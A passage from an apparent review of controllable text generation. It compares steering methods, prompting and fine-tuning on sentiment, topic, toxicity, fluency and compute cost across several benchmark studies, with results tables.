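| PPLM | 80.0 | 70.6 | 93.2 | 63.2 | 62.6 |
| GeDi | 82.3 | 83.2 | 94.9 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Plain prefixes | 81.6 | 82.4 | 88.3 | 20.8 | 42.5 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 89.5 | 86.7 | 93.8 | 37.7 | 45.1 |
| LatentOps | 91.1 | 69.4 | 94.6 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| PriorControl | 97.1 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 54.3 | 62.0 |

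PriorControl scores clearly highest on sentiment and topic, which were tested on 350 and 700 texts per method. On non-toxicity it beat only plain prefixes, but with 175 texts per method, gaps of three or four points may be due to chance. The paper attributes the weaker result to the latent space, which PriorControl reuses from intersection search. Moving the samples slightly away from the toxic Gaussian raised the non-toxicity score to 95.7. Plain prefixes have by far the lowest perplexity, but their texts are among the least varied.

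The ranking depends on settings and data. PriorControl's figures are for a sampling width of 0.6. At a width of 1, its topic score was 81.4, below those of GeDi and both kinds of prefix. With its original weights, which came from a larger training set, GeDi's sentiment score rose to 88.4 and its topic score to 90.8, but its perplexity also rose, to 134.1.

CriticControl wasn't included in this test, nor PriorControl in CriticControl's, and no later study appears to include both. The two methods can't be compared through others that were in both tests, because those methods' scores differ too much from one test to the other. GeDi, for example, produced positive text 84 per cent of the time in CriticControl's test and 70.7 per cent in this one.

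A second shared test includes other critics. *LiFi* (Shi, Cai and Yang, 2024) compared FUDGE, DExperts and DisCup's soft prompts with its own method, which trains adapters using a classifier's graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels. All of them used GPT-2 medium. The last two columns show how often a request for positive text succeeded.

| Method | Right topic (%) | Positive after neutral openings (%) | Positive after negative openings (%) |
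|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 76.1 | 95.4 | 43.1 |
| DExperts | 72.8 | 91.4 | 38.4 |
| DisCup | 54.5 | 83.7 | 26.9 |
| LiFi | 91.2 | 99.2 | 88.4 |

The two critic-guided methods beat DisCup, the soft prompt, throughout. DisCup had done much better in its own tests on GPT-2 Large, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the smaller base model held it back here. For the three older methods, the opening that the model had to continue affected the sentiment score more than the choice of method did. Sentiment scores therefore mean little unless we know which openings were used.

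### What the scores measure

Some of LiFi's success with negative openings comes from changing the subject. Given the opening "The worst of it all", it continued "is an imaginative and sometimes beautiful romantic comedy". Its adapters and the classifier that judged the result were both trained on film reviews. Someone who wanted a cheerful continuation of the original thought would probably reject this one.

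Human raters provide a check, but they often disagree with one another. In the PriorControl test, three raters scored each text from 1 to 5, and their agreement was 0.31 on a measure called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters used all five scores equally often, they would agree by chance 20 per cent of the time. A kappa of 0.31 would then mean that two raters gave the same score to about 45 per cent of the texts (0.2 + 0.31 · 0.8). The agreement is better than this suggests, because this measure treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Averages over many texts can also be fairly stable even when single ratings are noisy.

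The raters confirmed PriorControl's lead on sentiment, scoring it 4.05 against 3.28 for intersection search and 2.66 for GeDi with its original weights. On non-toxicity, they rated PriorControl above GeDi, 4.38 to 4.08, although its automatic score was lower, 90.7 to 95.4. Perplexity also did not match human ratings of fluency in the LiFi topic test. FUDGE had a slightly lower perplexity than LiFi, 38.3 against 40.6, but annotators rated its fluency 2.26 out of 3 and LiFi's 2.77.

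Another problem with the automatic toxicity scores is that they came from Perspective API, an online Google service whose model has changed without notice, shifting the results of studies that relied on it. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026. After that, researchers who want to compare a new method with the older ones will have to score both the old and new texts with a different tool.

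### From ChatGPT to current comparisons

The original GPT-2 models could not reliably follow instructions, so prompting was a weak alternative when researchers developed most of these methods. It became a stronger one when ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. The PriorControl paper reports a test of an early version of ChatGPT in an appendix, which asked it for five sentences with a given attribute and opening.

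| System | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity | Perplexity | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, late 2022 | 99.9 | 77.5 | 98.4 | 14.3 | 41.7 |
| PriorControl | 97.1 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 54.3 | 62.0 |

ChatGPT's weak topic score is due as much to the test as to the model. Its lowest result was 60.7 per cent for "world topic", a label that meant international news in the training data. The prompt did not explain this, and ChatGPT wrote about cities as centres of global exchange. PriorControl, trained on news reports, wrote that Abu Dhabi had declared independence from Iraq, which is false but sounds like world news. ChatGPT's low distinctness may be partly due to the request for five sentences in one reply, since the model tended to give them all the same structure.

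Instruction-following models soon became standard. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, assembled 17 tasks and ran nine methods on a subset of them. To their surprise, prompting beat the specialised methods on most of the tasks they tested. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *C3TG*, later compared methods on writing stories with several attributes at once. On one of their two data sets, a classifier found the requested attributes 89.5 per cent of the time with a prompt, 33.6 per cent with LatentOps, 32.4 with PPLM and 22.6 with PriorControl. But the older methods kept their original specifications, with only small changes for the new task, so much of the gap probably comes from weaker base models and attributes the methods were not designed for.

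A fair comparison must apply every method to the same instruction-following model. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts this way on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each concept, the trained methods could use 144 examples, half of them containing the concept, while another language model wrote the prompt for the prompting method. The steered models answered ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

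The final score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the final score zero, so a method can't make up for nonsense by mentioning the concept often.

| Method | 2B model | 9B model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
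| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

LoReFT is an activation edit learned by ordinary gradient training, though Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. It performed as well as prompting on the smaller model. ReFT-r1 jointly trains one direction to detect a concept and steer towards it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many separate features, each of which can serve as a steering vector.

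Prompting scored about 50% higher on the larger model, while the other methods improved little or not at all. Prompting depends on how well a model follows instructions, so its lead may be wider on the far larger models now in use, though AxBench did not test any. The linear probe's direction was among the best for detecting a concept, but adding it to the activations hardly steered the text. This result is not a test of LiSeCo's adaptive edits.

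Two papers from 2026 argue that activation edits can do better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to choose and label the autoencoder features and came close to AxBench's reference result for LoRA. That is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, unlike the usual steering methods. They trained small models to imitate this pattern by setting a separate steering strength for each token. Their method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on tests of steering a model's persona.

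### Broad aims and exact words

How specific the request is also affects the comparison. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested each aim at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broadest request was to sound highly enthusiastic, the next was to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific was to include the word "hooray". They covered personality, sentiment and features of language on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table averages their scores over the models and domains. Each score is a harmonic mean like AxBench's, but out of 4.

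| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Written instruction | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference between average activations | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

RePS learns a steering vector from pairs of wanted and unwanted answers. Both this vector and the simple one worked about as well as a plain instruction for broad aims, but the simple vector was almost useless for exact wording, such as using the word "hooray" once in a suitable place. One likely reason is that it pushes every token in the same direction.

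Xu and colleagues think this explains part of AxBench's result, because many of its concepts are narrow. They also warn that a language model used as a judge can be biased and may give too much or too little credit for detailed requirements. A program can easily check for a required word, so judge bias is unlikely to explain the large gap in the last column.

### Where prompting is weaker

Prompts seem to produce broad attributes less strongly than the best vectors. On how clearly the answers expressed a broad aim, RePS scored 2.97, compared with 2.57 for the instruction and 2.82 with examples. However, its answers were less relevant or less fluent, which cancelled this advantage. The comparison of 23 methods on Gemma-2 models found the same trade-off. Someone who wants a very strong style and can accept some loss of quality may therefore prefer a vector.

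It is also hard to specify an exact strength in words. Li and colleagues asked for stories with fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0, as measured by classifiers. Prompting missed its targets by 0.19 on average. Their own system, which used the classifiers' scores to tell a language model how to rewrite the text, missed by 0.08. The comparison was uneven because a plain prompt gives the model no information about what a classifier would score as 0.7. Latent-space methods and steering vectors at least give the user a number to adjust.

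Prompting is also weak at controlling form. Ashok and Póczos found that it matched human performance on most stylistic tasks but fell behind on structural ones. The early ChatGPT likewise largely failed to follow the requested sentence length. Prompting may also work less well for long texts, but the evidence doesn't show this. AxBench stopped at 128 tokens, Xu and colleagues tested only single replies, and the earlier experiment with the instruction "Very nontoxic:" found no increase in toxicity after 512 tokens.

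### What each method costs

The easiest method to set up is often not the fastest to run. The next table shows what each method requires for a new attribute and how long it takes to generate a token, where 1 is the time the uncontrolled model takes. The times for GeDi and PPLM come from the GeDi experiments on GPT-2 XL. The other measured times come from Shi and colleagues, who used GPT-2 Medium and generated one text at a time.

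| Controller | Needed for a new attribute | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The instruction | About 1 |
| Steering vector | Contrasting examples, 144 in AxBench | About 1 |
| DisCup | A classifier and a trained soft prompt | 1.25 |
| LiFi | A classifier and trained adapters | 1.40 |
| GeDi | A fine-tuned small language model | 1.6 |
| DExperts | Two fine-tuned small language models | 1.89 |
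| FUDGE | A trained critic | 4.70 |
| PPLM | A word list or one-layer classifier | 52 |
| PriorControl | 2,500 to 5,000 labelled sentences and a retrained flow | Not reported |

PPLM suits someone who needs a few texts with an unusual attribute right away, while a service that writes millions would soon make up for the time spent training a soft prompt. PriorControl chooses its vector once per text, so its time per token should be close to that of a prefix. A critic would account for a smaller share of the total time if the base model grew and the critic stayed the same size.

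An instruction needs no training data, but it takes up room in the model's input. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studied a controller that takes up no room there and works through a service that accepts adjustments to the logits. The controller is a single list of numbers, one per vocabulary token, which the service adds to the logits at every step. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues calculated the numbers from sampled texts, rewards and token probabilities, without gradients. The list had about 128,000 entries, compared with some 10 million trained parameters for LoRA.

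Their tests covered mathematics rather than tone or topic, and the gains were small. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on competition problems rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. When the goal was shorter answers, the list cut the average length from 941 to 864 tokens, while LoRA cut it to 466. The list applies the same adjustment whatever the text so far, so it could make "thrilling" more likely everywhere but could not treat "a thrilling film" differently from "a thrilling escape from a dull film".
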